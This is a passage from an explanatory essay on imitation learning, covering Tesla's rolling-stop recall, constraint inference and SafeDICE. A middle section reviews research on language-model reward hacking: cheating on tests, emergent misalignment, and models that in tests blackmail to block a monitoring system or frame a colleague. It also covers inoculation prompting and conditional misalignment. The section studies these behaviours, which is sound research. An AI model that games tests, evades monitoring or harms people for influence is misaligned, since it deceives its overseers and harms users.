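- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla's FSD Beta had a "rolling stop" function that, under some conditions, let the car go through a stop sign without stopping completely. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes related to the function. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable it and told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that a software update would do so. Engineers can switch off a programmed function like this one, but they can't do the same with a habit learned from video.

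Fortune (2023) reported a larger recall the following year, of 362,758 cars. The reasons included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits, but this recall also came before version 12.

The later US investigations don't establish that imitation caused any violation. In 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, into about 2.9 million cars after 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports involved running red lights or entering opposing lanes. At least some of the cars that crashed after entering an intersection on red seem to have stopped completely first, which doesn't look like a rolling stop copied from human drivers.

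By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from its mandatory reporting scheme and 4 media reports about traffic violations by Tesla's self-driving system. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to explain the causes. The listed violations included running red lights, wrong-way driving and improper lane use, but not stop sign violations specifically. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026 (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

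*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was on during the crash, which happened in New Jersey. This doesn't establish whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, or why it failed to stop.

Speeding is just as hard to trace to imitation. In June 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration objected to FSD exceeding speed limits, but Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* notes that this depends on a speed profile the driver chooses. In Belgian tests described in Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, the car sped in 55% of 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h. In 90% of those zones, it displayed a limit of 50 km/h. A car that uses the wrong limit can speed without having learned the habit from anyone. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active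 school zones* (2026) concerns a petition about Tesla's robotaxis that identifies no cause.

### Adding a penalty for crashes

Waymo, another developer of self-driving cars, found that imitation alone wasn't safe enough, even with about 30 million examples of human driving. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) altered some of the recorded trips so that the car drifted off course, creating collisions and road departures that the drivers had avoided. They added training losses that penalised these events. For some examples they switched off the imitation loss, so the policy learned from the penalties instead.

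*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning on over 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most challenging ones, adding simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road reduced failures by over 38%. These failures were collisions and road departures, so the result is weak evidence of whether the policy obeyed traffic rules.

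*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later trained a driving policy in photorealistic copies of real streets, combining imitation with rewards for avoiding collisions and staying close to the human driver's path. None of the rewards required the policy to stop at a stop sign. Its collision rate was a third of that of policies trained by imitation alone.

All three projects assume that people drive well but that recordings of their driving include too few dangerous situations. Rolling through a stop sign is the opposite problem, because the recordings include many examples of it and the behaviour is wrong.

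Suppose 95 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and 5 stop. Let *q* be the policy's probability of rolling, and add a penalty λ for each roll. Training then minimises

−0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q) + λq

The slope of this function is zero when λq² − (1 + λ)q + 0.95 = 0, which gives these results:

| Penalty per roll (λ) | Probability of rolling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9.4% |
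| 100 | 0.95% |

A large enough penalty on rolling through stop signs makes the policy roll rarely, but it will still roll sometimes as long as it imitates people who do. If the policy instead always takes the likelier action, any penalty above 1.8 makes it stop at every sign.

A penalty on crashes is much weaker. With one crash per million rolls, a penalty of 1,000 per crash averages 0.001 per roll, so the policy still rolls 95% of the time. Reducing that rate to 9.4% would take a penalty of 10 million per crash. The simulator would also have to reproduce a one-in-a-million risk accurately.

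*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020) trains separate policies to imitate different driving styles, then adds a controller, trained with reinforcement learning, to switch between them. This could help a car choose between a cautious and an assertive style. But if the drivers imitated for both styles roll through stop signs, switching between the two won't teach the car to stop.

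A policy that never sees human driving can't pick up human habits. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. It averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation, so competent simulated driving doesn't require human recordings. However, the policy learns only from its rewards and simulator, so its designers have to build in every rule they want it to follow.

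### Inferring rules from what drivers avoid

Writing down every rule is laborious, so some researchers try to infer the rules from demonstrations. Inverse constraint learning assumes that the demonstrator's reward is known and looks for higher-reward behaviour that the demonstrator avoided. For example, if a van driver in a hurry never takes a short cut along the pavement, driving there is probably forbidden.

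A common model makes better-paying behaviour exponentially more likely. If *R* is the reward for a behaviour, then

P(behaviour) = exp(R) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over everything the driver is allowed to do. Forbidding an option removes it from Z, which makes the remaining options more probable. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly add whichever constraint makes the demonstrations most probable.

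Suppose rolling through a stop sign is worth 3 units more than stopping, because it saves time. A driver under no rule would stop with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, while a driver who must stop always does. Seeing one driver stop therefore multiplies the odds that he is following a rule by about 21, and a few more stops would leave little doubt.

The method works well here because the driver gives something up. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the driver was following a rule or a preference. But a single driver also avoids many legal things. A van driver with no deliveries at the station never enters its forecourt, so a rule banning everyone from it would fit his recordings as well as no rule would.

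Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, address this with demonstrators who have different tasks but share the same constraints. Their example is a kitchen robot, which shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much of the task's reward as possible without incurring more cost than the demonstrators do.
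2. Raise the cost of whatever these policies do more often than the demonstrators, using one cost function for all the tasks.

If the policies earn extra reward by breaking plates, the second step penalizes breaking plates. If one task's demonstrators do something that another's avoid, the shared cost function is less likely to penalize it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots.

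The same reasoning applies to a van driver and a taxi driver in a city where taxis may use bus lanes and vans may not.

| Behaviour | Van driver | Taxi driver | Inferred from the van alone | Inferred from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive along the pavement | Never | Never | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Enter the station forecourt | Never | Often | Possibly forbidden | Allowed |
| Use the bus lane | Never | Often | Forbidden | Allowed |
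| Roll through a stop sign | Often | Often | Allowed | Allowed |

Adding the taxi's demonstrations corrects the mistake about the forecourt, but it also removes a real rule, because the taxi is allowed in the bus lane and the van is not. A delivery vehicle that learned from both drivers might use the bus lane. The method relies on the assumption that every demonstrator is subject to the same constraints.

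### When 95 of 100 drivers roll

The stop sign is a different problem because the same rule applies to everyone and almost everyone breaks it. With rolling worth 3 units more than stopping, the model without a rule predicts that 95.3 of 100 drivers will roll, which almost exactly matches the recordings. A strict rule against rolling gives zero probability to even one roll, so the method rejects that rule.

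The method needs drivers with varied tasks to rule out false constraints, but each added driver also raises the risk of discarding a real one. It keeps a strict shared constraint only if no driver breaks it. If 5% of drivers broke some rule, the chance that none of 100 independently chosen drivers did so would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

A designer could tolerate some violations by forbidding anything that fewer than, say, 10% of drivers do. The policy would then still follow a rule that 5% of drivers break. But if 95% of drivers make rolling stops, the threshold would have to be above 95% to forbid them. That threshold would also forbid a turn that 60% of drivers take, because the other 40% were going elsewhere.

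Replacing the strict rule with a penalty doesn't help much either. Let *g* be the benefit of rolling and *c* the inferred penalty. A 95% rolling rate gives

g − c = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

If *g* is 3, the penalty is only 0.06. If *g* is 5, the penalty is 2.06, so drivers feel some pressure to stop, but not enough. The recordings determine only the difference between *g* and the penalty, so the inferred penalty depends on how much the designer thinks drivers value their time. Even with the larger penalty, a learner with a benefit of only 1 would still roll about 26% of the time.

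The five drivers who stopped are more informative if the recordings also identify them at other signs. If every driver had the same 5% chance of stopping at each sign, the chance of one driver stopping at 20 signs in a row would be about 1 in 10²⁶. Five drivers who did this would clearly be a separate group following its own rule. A learner could find that group by sorting the recordings by hidden intent, as Seo and Unhelkar's method does.

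A learner that finds a group of drivers who always stop still can't tell from that whether it should imitate them. Those drivers might be obeying the law, or their insurer might be monitoring them. Another small group might always stop to read messages. Someone who knows the law, or has decided what the learner should do, has to choose which group it imitates.

Drivers may also share a constraint that differs from the legal one. Suppose nobody drives faster than 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, because the speed cameras only catch drivers above 65. Inverse constraint learning could correctly recover the 65 km/h limit that drivers follow, but the learner would still be speeding.

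When the recorded drivers don't stop at stop signs, the requirement to stop has to come from outside the demonstrations. A designer can program it, penalise violations during training, or select recordings in which drivers stop. Designers can also choose bad rules, as Tesla's engineers did when they programmed the rolling stop that the company later recalled. Rigid rules can also cause trouble when a police officer waves traffic through a stop sign or an obstacle blocks the lane. But people can inspect a written rule and argue about it.

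### Marking some trips as undesirable

Instead of writing the rule, someone can mark trips that break it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, use a small set of undesirable demonstrations and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. SafeDICE treats the unlabelled data as a mixture and subtracts the undesirable part. If U is how often each state and action occurs in the unlabelled data, B is its frequency in the undesirable data, and α is the share of bad behaviour in the mixture, then the good behaviour is

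G = (U − αB) / (1 − α)

At the stop sign, 95% of the unlabelled drivers roll, and so does every driver marked as undesirable. With α = 0.95, the probability of rolling becomes (0.95 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0, and the probability of stopping becomes 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the learner copies the 5% who stopped. It also keeps what the other 95% did well. For example, if the unlabelled and undesirable drivers keep to their lanes equally often, the subtraction leaves that frequency unchanged.

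This is much better than discarding every bad driver's whole trip, but it is sensitive to small errors when good examples are rare. If the designer sets α at 0.90 instead of 0.95, the learner rolls half the time. Sampling error has a similar effect. If 96 of the 100 unlabelled drivers rolled and α stayed at 0.95, the learner would roll 20% of the time, because dividing by 0.05 multiplies the error by 20.

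In experiments by Jang, Kim and colleagues, SafeDICE learned safer policies than the methods they compared it with, without earning less reward. However, it needs some good behaviour in the unlabelled data. If all 100 drivers rolled through the stop sign, subtracting the undesirable behaviour would leave no good behaviour there to copy.

*Learning What to Do and What Not to Do* (2025) uses labelled examples of both kinds. It trains the learner to stay close to the good examples, G, and far from the bad ones, B, by minimising

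KL(learner ‖ G) − α KL(learner ‖ B)

In this formula, α sets how strongly the bad examples push the learner away, and training is stable when α is below 1. For a single decision, the best policy is proportional to (G/Bᵅ) raised to the power 1/(1 − α). Suppose the supposedly good drivers stop only 60% of the time and the bad ones 5%. With α = 0.5, the weights are 0.6²/0.05 = 7.2 for stopping and 0.4²/0.95 = 0.17 for rolling through, so the learner stops about 98% of the time, more often than the good drivers it was told to copy.

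Labels can therefore correct a habit that even the better drivers have. People often find it easier to recognise a bad trip than to write a formula that covers every junction. But the labels reflect the labellers' own standards of good driving, and people who roll through stop signs may not think to mark a rolling stop as bad.

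## Language models trained on examples of cheating a test

In machine learning, reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure, much as a driver might brake for a speed camera and speed up once past it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users and hovers near them while its battery drains dangerously. It also cites a formal definition, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward.

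Suppose a user asks a language model for a function that adds up the digits of a number, and supplies one test: 123 should give 6. A function that always returns 6 passes the test but is right for only 28 of the numbers from 0 to 999. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) catch such functions with two more tests that the model never sees. They count a solution as correct if it passes all three tests, and as a hack if it passes the one in the prompt but fails the other two.

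Whoever wrote the function that always returns 6 wanted to pass the test, and the function passed. But a language model trained on that code is meant to help users who want their digits added up. Like the driver who rolls through a stop sign, the programmer saved himself effort in a way that harms others, and the recorded example ends before the harm appears.

### From harmless cheats to other misbehaviour

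In August 2025, Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues published *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of cheating on harmless tasks, and reported that models trained on it also misbehaved in other ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data. For comparison, they used the dataset's controls, closely matched examples without the cheating.

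They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to cheating and sampled 100 answers to each. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers scoring below 50 counted as misaligned. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after training on the cheating examples but not after training on the controls. The effect was weaker in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with security holes and not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, insecure code caused more misalignment than the cheating examples did.

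Training a model to exploit some loopholes can also make it exploit others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. After training on some loopholes, GPT-OSS models exploited unfamiliar ones more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

A learner that discovers tricks through trial and error can go wrong in a similar way. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, told it about some loopholes, and rewarded it for passing. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end.

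Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations that allowed more serious misbehavior. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to increase its own influence. The overall misalignment score averages these two tests with eight ratings from an automated auditor. The score rose to between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs as the models learned to cheat. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

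This doesn't happen in every setting. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working with other open models at the UK AI Security Institute, found low misalignment in every test except the one about framing a colleague, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by another group, reports the result described in its title.

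### Keeping only the honest answers

An obvious safeguard is to delete the demonstrations that cheat. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed that this can fail even when the filter makes no mistakes. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test was wrong. The system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant making special exceptions for the wrong ones. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
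2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, which they checked with a language-model judge and by hand. This left 146 training examples.
3. They took out the system prompt that encouraged cheating and trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, including the reasoning before each answer.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the honest answers with the prompt left in place reduced cheating.

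The filter removed solutions that cheated but kept reasoning about cheating, which may explain the result. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding an exception to get around the incorrect tests, then solved the problem correctly.

A simple model shows how honest answers could increase cheating:

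cheating rate = P(considers cheating) × P(cheats, having considered it)

Suppose a model considers cheating on 10% of problems and cheats on half of those, for an overall rate of 5%. Training on the filtered examples might make it consider cheating on 40% of problems but cheat on only a quarter of those, which doubles the overall rate to 10%. If the model had instead considered cheating on 80% of problems before training and cheated on half of those, the same training would lower its overall rate from 40% to 10%.

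Results from other models fit this pattern. When Azarbal and colleagues trained them on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated a lot. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the prompt left in. The transfer to different models suggests that at least part of the effect came from the readable reasoning, unlike the effect of the cat-loving teacher's numbers.

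Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on the honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as training only on examples of cheating. That comparison is less striking than it sounds because, as a commenter on their post pointed out, the training on cheating examples kept the instruction to cheat in the prompt, which may have limited what the model learned.

The experiment covers one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But the result shows that a demonstration can be unsafe to copy even when its outcome is honest.

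Training examples that show the model rejecting the cheat might help. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that were meant to repair a bug from its description but looked up the published fix instead. The developers turned such cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues honestly. They report that this improved alignment but give no figures. These examples also contain reasoning about cheating, so it would be worth checking whether the correction outweighs the harm that Azarbal and colleagues found.

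The labels are rarely perfect in ordinary training either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the reward, and warns that a rising reward can hide a growing share of cheating. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the share of passes obtained by cheating rises from 10% to 60%. The rate of honest success then falls from 45% to 32%. The paper argues that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, however complete, because the record's only information about correctness is the check's verdicts. A filter needs other evidence, such as hidden tests or a person who reads the code.

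### A bad habit or a bad character

The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour has two common explanations. Training may give the model a narrow habit, so that it cheats more in situations like those in the examples. Or the model may infer what kind of agent would produce such examples and act like that agent in other situations too.

Two examples of cheating could be enough for the model to make this inference. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that a helpful assistant wrote its training examples and assigns the other 1% to an unscrupulous writer who would do anything for a score. The assistant cheats 1% of the time and the unscrupulous writer 90%. One example of cheating multiplies the odds on the unscrupulous writer by 90, which raises his probability from 1% to 48%. A second example raises it to 99%. If the model then answers every question as he would, its advice on money and medicine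 will change as well.

After training on examples of cheating, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which a narrow habit of cheating doesn't explain. The matched controls show that the cheating, rather than the format or subject of the examples, caused these answers, but they don't show what the model learned from the cheating.

A control for insecure code is more informative. Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure programs but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. If a habit of writing insecure code caused the misalignment, both kinds of training should have produced it. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 wrote insecure code at a similar rate after either kind. But it showed almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions after training on the teaching requests. I think this is the best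 evidence that models learn something about the writer's character, or at least about the reasons for the behaviour.

Jose and Stastny changed what Llama associated with cheating by training it on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, its answers to ethical questions focused much more on consequences. This didn't happen when the model learned to cheat without the documents. So how training documents describe cheating can affect what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

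The model's inference from its training examples needn't be sensible. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training it to express popular tastes didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the examples, but liking recorder solos doesn't seem malign. The model may just associate unusual preferences with other unusual behaviour.

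Models also learn the narrow habit. When Tan and colleagues prevented most of the broader misalignment, the models still cheated on new tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. The Qwen models that used unfamiliar loopholes only on request also seem to have learned a skill without a general willingness to use it. A habit of thinking about the tests is enough to explain Azarbal and colleagues' result, since they tested the model on the same kind of problem as in training.

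### Asking for the cheat

If a model misbehaves because of what the examples imply about their writer, the training prompt can provide a more innocent explanation. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. In the calculation above, a helpful assistant who has been told to cheat might do so 90% of the time, the same rate as the unscrupulous writer. Each example would then multiply the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the probability of the unscrupulous writer would stay at 1%.

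Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on programs that all cheated, paired with instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When later prompted without these instructions, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the same programs without the instructions. When trained with two of the four instructions, it also solved more problems than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned from the cheating programs how to follow instructions and write valid code.

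Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to address the wider misalignment. It substantially reduced the misalignment caused by cheating examples, insecure code and unpopular tastes, but mostly left the narrow behaviour in place. A developer who wants to stop the cheating itself therefore probably needs a prompt that describes the cheating.

Two later studies found that inoculation prompting also works in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time during training with an inoculation prompt, but almost never did so after the prompt was removed. Jose and Stastny told Llama during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

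The researchers also tried to teach the model in advance that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses, so that the training prompts wouldn't need changing. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting it this way and trained Llama on them before the reinforcement learning. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than every run without the documents. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion of reward hacking would have thought the safeguard was working.

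Golechha and colleagues' experiments didn't reproduce the benefit of inoculation. Jose and Stastny describe the experiments as showing no measurable benefit, and average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked the model to hack. In reply to a commenter, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions. Their result is a reason to test the method on each new model, but it isn't strong evidence that the method fails.

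The wording of the prompt matters a lot. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Tan and colleagues found that calling the assistant malicious almost eliminated misalignment from training on insecure code, while calling it evil was less effective.

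Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. Across four experiments, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it worked as an inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule didn't help with Qwen2-7B, which never cheated when asked because it hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

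There are other costs:

- The developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance. A cheat that nobody has noticed won't appear in the prompt.
- Longer training can weaken the protection, as Anthropic also notes on its page about Wichers and colleagues' study.
- In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds.

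In experiments, applying inoculation to data without any misbehaviour didn't significantly reduce performance on the tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions.

### When a prompt resembles the training data

A model can pass an ordinary test for emergent misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They tested models trained on insecure code with three safeguards: mixing harmless conversations into the training data, training on harmless conversations afterwards, and using requests that give a legitimate reason for the code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same kind of general questions.

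| Safeguard and model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 80% harmless data mixed in, GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 80% harmless data mixed in, GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards, GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Legitimate reason in the request, GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the prompt asked the model to fill in its answer as Python text. Mixing in harmless data made the models look safe on the ordinary questions, but a large problem remained. Further training on harmless examples worked much better, although the remaining rate was about ten times the rate with an ordinary prompt.

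Inoculation can leave the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. They also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100% in the models where inoculation had worked. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced the name at a substantial rate.

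These models had learned from text that they hadn't written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and an inoculated model makes those attempts after being told to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written under an inoculation prompt. Under the same prompt, 11.6% of the trained model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Harmless prompts with similar wording no longer caused any misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

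These results raise a doubt about how inoculation works, because a model trained with any fixed prompt might learn to behave one way when the prompt is present and another when it is absent, whatever the prompt says. To examine this, Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reran seven earlier experiments, including one with *School of Reward Hacks*. They used weaker models and only one training run for each data point.

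The original controls suggest that the prompt's meaning matters too. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write code in a particular language, were much less effective than instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention insecure code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. A change of prompt alone wouldn't explain these differences. But an inoculated model may still have learned the misbehaviour and tied it to the prompt, so a user who happens to write something similar could bring it back.

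## Learning to drive from traffic with other destinations

Unlike a language model trained on examples of cheating, a car that learns from the traffic around it mostly sees acceptable behaviour from drivers who are going somewhere else. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this situation. The learner estimates each driver's unknown goal separately from the road features that all drivers share, and uses its own goal to decide whose driving to copy.

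The learner drives in a simulator and receives its own reward. It also receives recordings of other drivers' states and actions. The recordings are labeled by driver and don't include the drivers' rewards.

### What following a driver is worth

The method splits every reward into two parts. The features φ(s, a) are a list of numbers that describe one moment, such as how much progress the car makes and how much space it leaves to the car in front. The preferences *w* are the weights that an agent puts on those features. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the reward:

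r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

All drivers share the same features, and only their preferences differ.

Successor features are the discounted totals of the features that an agent can expect to collect in future:

Ψᵏ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here the agent starts in state *s*, takes action *a*, and from then on drives as driver *k* does. Nothing in this formula depends on what driver *k* wants, only on where his driving leads. The learner can therefore work out what following him would be worth to itself by using its own preferences:

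value of following driver k = Ψᵏ(s, a) · w

Suppose driver 1 makes 1 unit of progress at every step and leaves 0.2 units of space, while driver 2 makes 0.3 units of progress and leaves 0.9 units of space. With γ = 0.9, a constant amount per step adds up to ten times that amount, so their successor features are (10, 2) and (3, 9). The learner also has its own policy of pulling over and stopping, with successor features (0, 8).

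| Learner's preferences (progress, space) | Follow driver 1 | Follow driver 2 | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | 4.4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| (−1, 0.1) | −9.8 | −2.1 | 0.8 |

A cautious learner should follow driver 2 and a hurried one should follow driver 1. In the last row the car has a flat tyre, so every unit of progress does damage. Copying either driver would be harmful, and the learner does better with its own policy.

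Generalised policy improvement turns this comparison into a rule for acting. In each state, the learner considers every action combined with every policy on its list, including its own, and takes the action with the highest value:

action = the *a* that maximises the largest of Ψ¹(s, a) · w, Ψ²(s, a) · w, …, Ψᵒʷⁿ(s, a) · w

If the successor features are accurate, the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy on the list.

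Choosing again at every step does the learner no harm here, although it made the clone fail on the street with a goal at each end. If the learner values the right-hand end at 0.7 and the left-hand end at 0.3, then from the middle, following the driver headed right is worth 0.244 and following the driver headed left is worth 0.105. After one step to the right, the first value rises and the second falls, so the learner keeps going right.

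A learner that chooses again each hour can even end up doing something that no demonstrator did. In the courier firm's problem, a learner that values letters and parcels equally earns 10 by always carrying letters. Carrying one mixed load and then only letters is worth 1.67 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.67, so the rule selects the mixed load. It selects a mixed load again every hour for the same reason, and the learner ends up earning 16.7. Neither expert carried a mixed load, so the learner would have to try one itself to find out what it is worth.

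### Learning the features from strangers

In practice the learner has neither the features nor the successor features. Filos and colleagues' algorithm learns both, along with everyone's preferences, by repeating four steps:

1. Explain each driver's actions. For driver *k*, find successor features Ψᵏ and preferences wᵏ that make his recorded actions probable, assuming that he takes action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(Ψᵏ(s, a) · wᵏ).
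2. Recover the shared features. Find one function φ that is consistent with every driver's successor features.
3. Fit the learner's own preferences. Find the *w* for which φ · w best matches the rewards that the learner has received.
4. Act by generalised policy improvement, record what happens, and use the new experience to improve the features and the learner's own successor features.

Step 1 is behavioural cloning with the model of choice used in inverse constraint learning, in which better options are exponentially more likely.

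Step 2 runs a standard calculation backwards. Normally a programmer specifies the features and the computer adds them up into successor features. Here the computer starts with the totals and subtracts:

φ(s, a) = Ψᵏ(s, a) − γΨᵏ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Driver 1's successor features are (10, 2) both now and one step later, so his features at this moment are (10, 2) − 0.9 × (10, 2) = (1, 0.2), as they should be. Filos and colleagues call this inverse temporal difference learning.

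Step 3 is ordinary regression. Suppose the learner receives a reward of 0.44 for driving like driver 1 for a moment and 0.72 for driving like driver 2. Then

1.0w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 0.44 and 0.3w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 0.72

which gives w = (0.3, 0.7). Two rewards are enough to determine two preferences once the features are right, and this is why the learner can adapt quickly to a new goal.

The rule for acting in step 4 does not use the drivers' own preferences, wᵏ. The algorithm needs them to explain the recordings, but the learner never pursues them, which is an advantage over ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

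A rule that always takes the highest estimate favours policies whose value the learner has overestimated. In the flat-tyre example, overestimating driver 2's value by 3 would be enough to make the learner follow him. Filos and colleagues reduce this risk by training two estimates of each set of successor features and acting pessimistically on them.

### Highway, roundabout and coins

The main tests took place on a simulated highway, where the learner watched the five nearest cars. Filos and colleagues compared their method with behavioural cloning, with SQIL (an imitation method that uses reinforcement learning), and with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method that ignores the other cars. They tried three kinds of traffic:

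- When the other drivers had the same objective as the learner, cloning and SQIL learned fastest. DQN was slow, and PsiPhi-learning came close to the imitators.
- When the other cars stood still but the learner had to speed up and reach a particular lane, the imitators did very badly. PsiPhi-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.
- When drivers differed in their target speed, preferred lane and following distance, PsiPhi-learning clearly outperformed every other method.

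The last result is the most relevant to real traffic, and the method's consistency across all three is impressive. But Filos and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, with scripted drivers who were close to optimal for their own goals. The second scenario, which they call adversarial, involves a parked car rather than deliberate deception. A learner that uses its own rewards to value each driver should also stop following one who leads it to the wrong places, unlike the DeepMind agent with its misleading companion, but these experiments don't test that.

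PsiPhi-learning consistently outperformed the alternatives in FruitBot, a video game it learned from screen pixels, despite having a mixed group of demonstrators. One demonstrator collected both fruit and other objects, another avoided the fruit, and a third pressed buttons at random.

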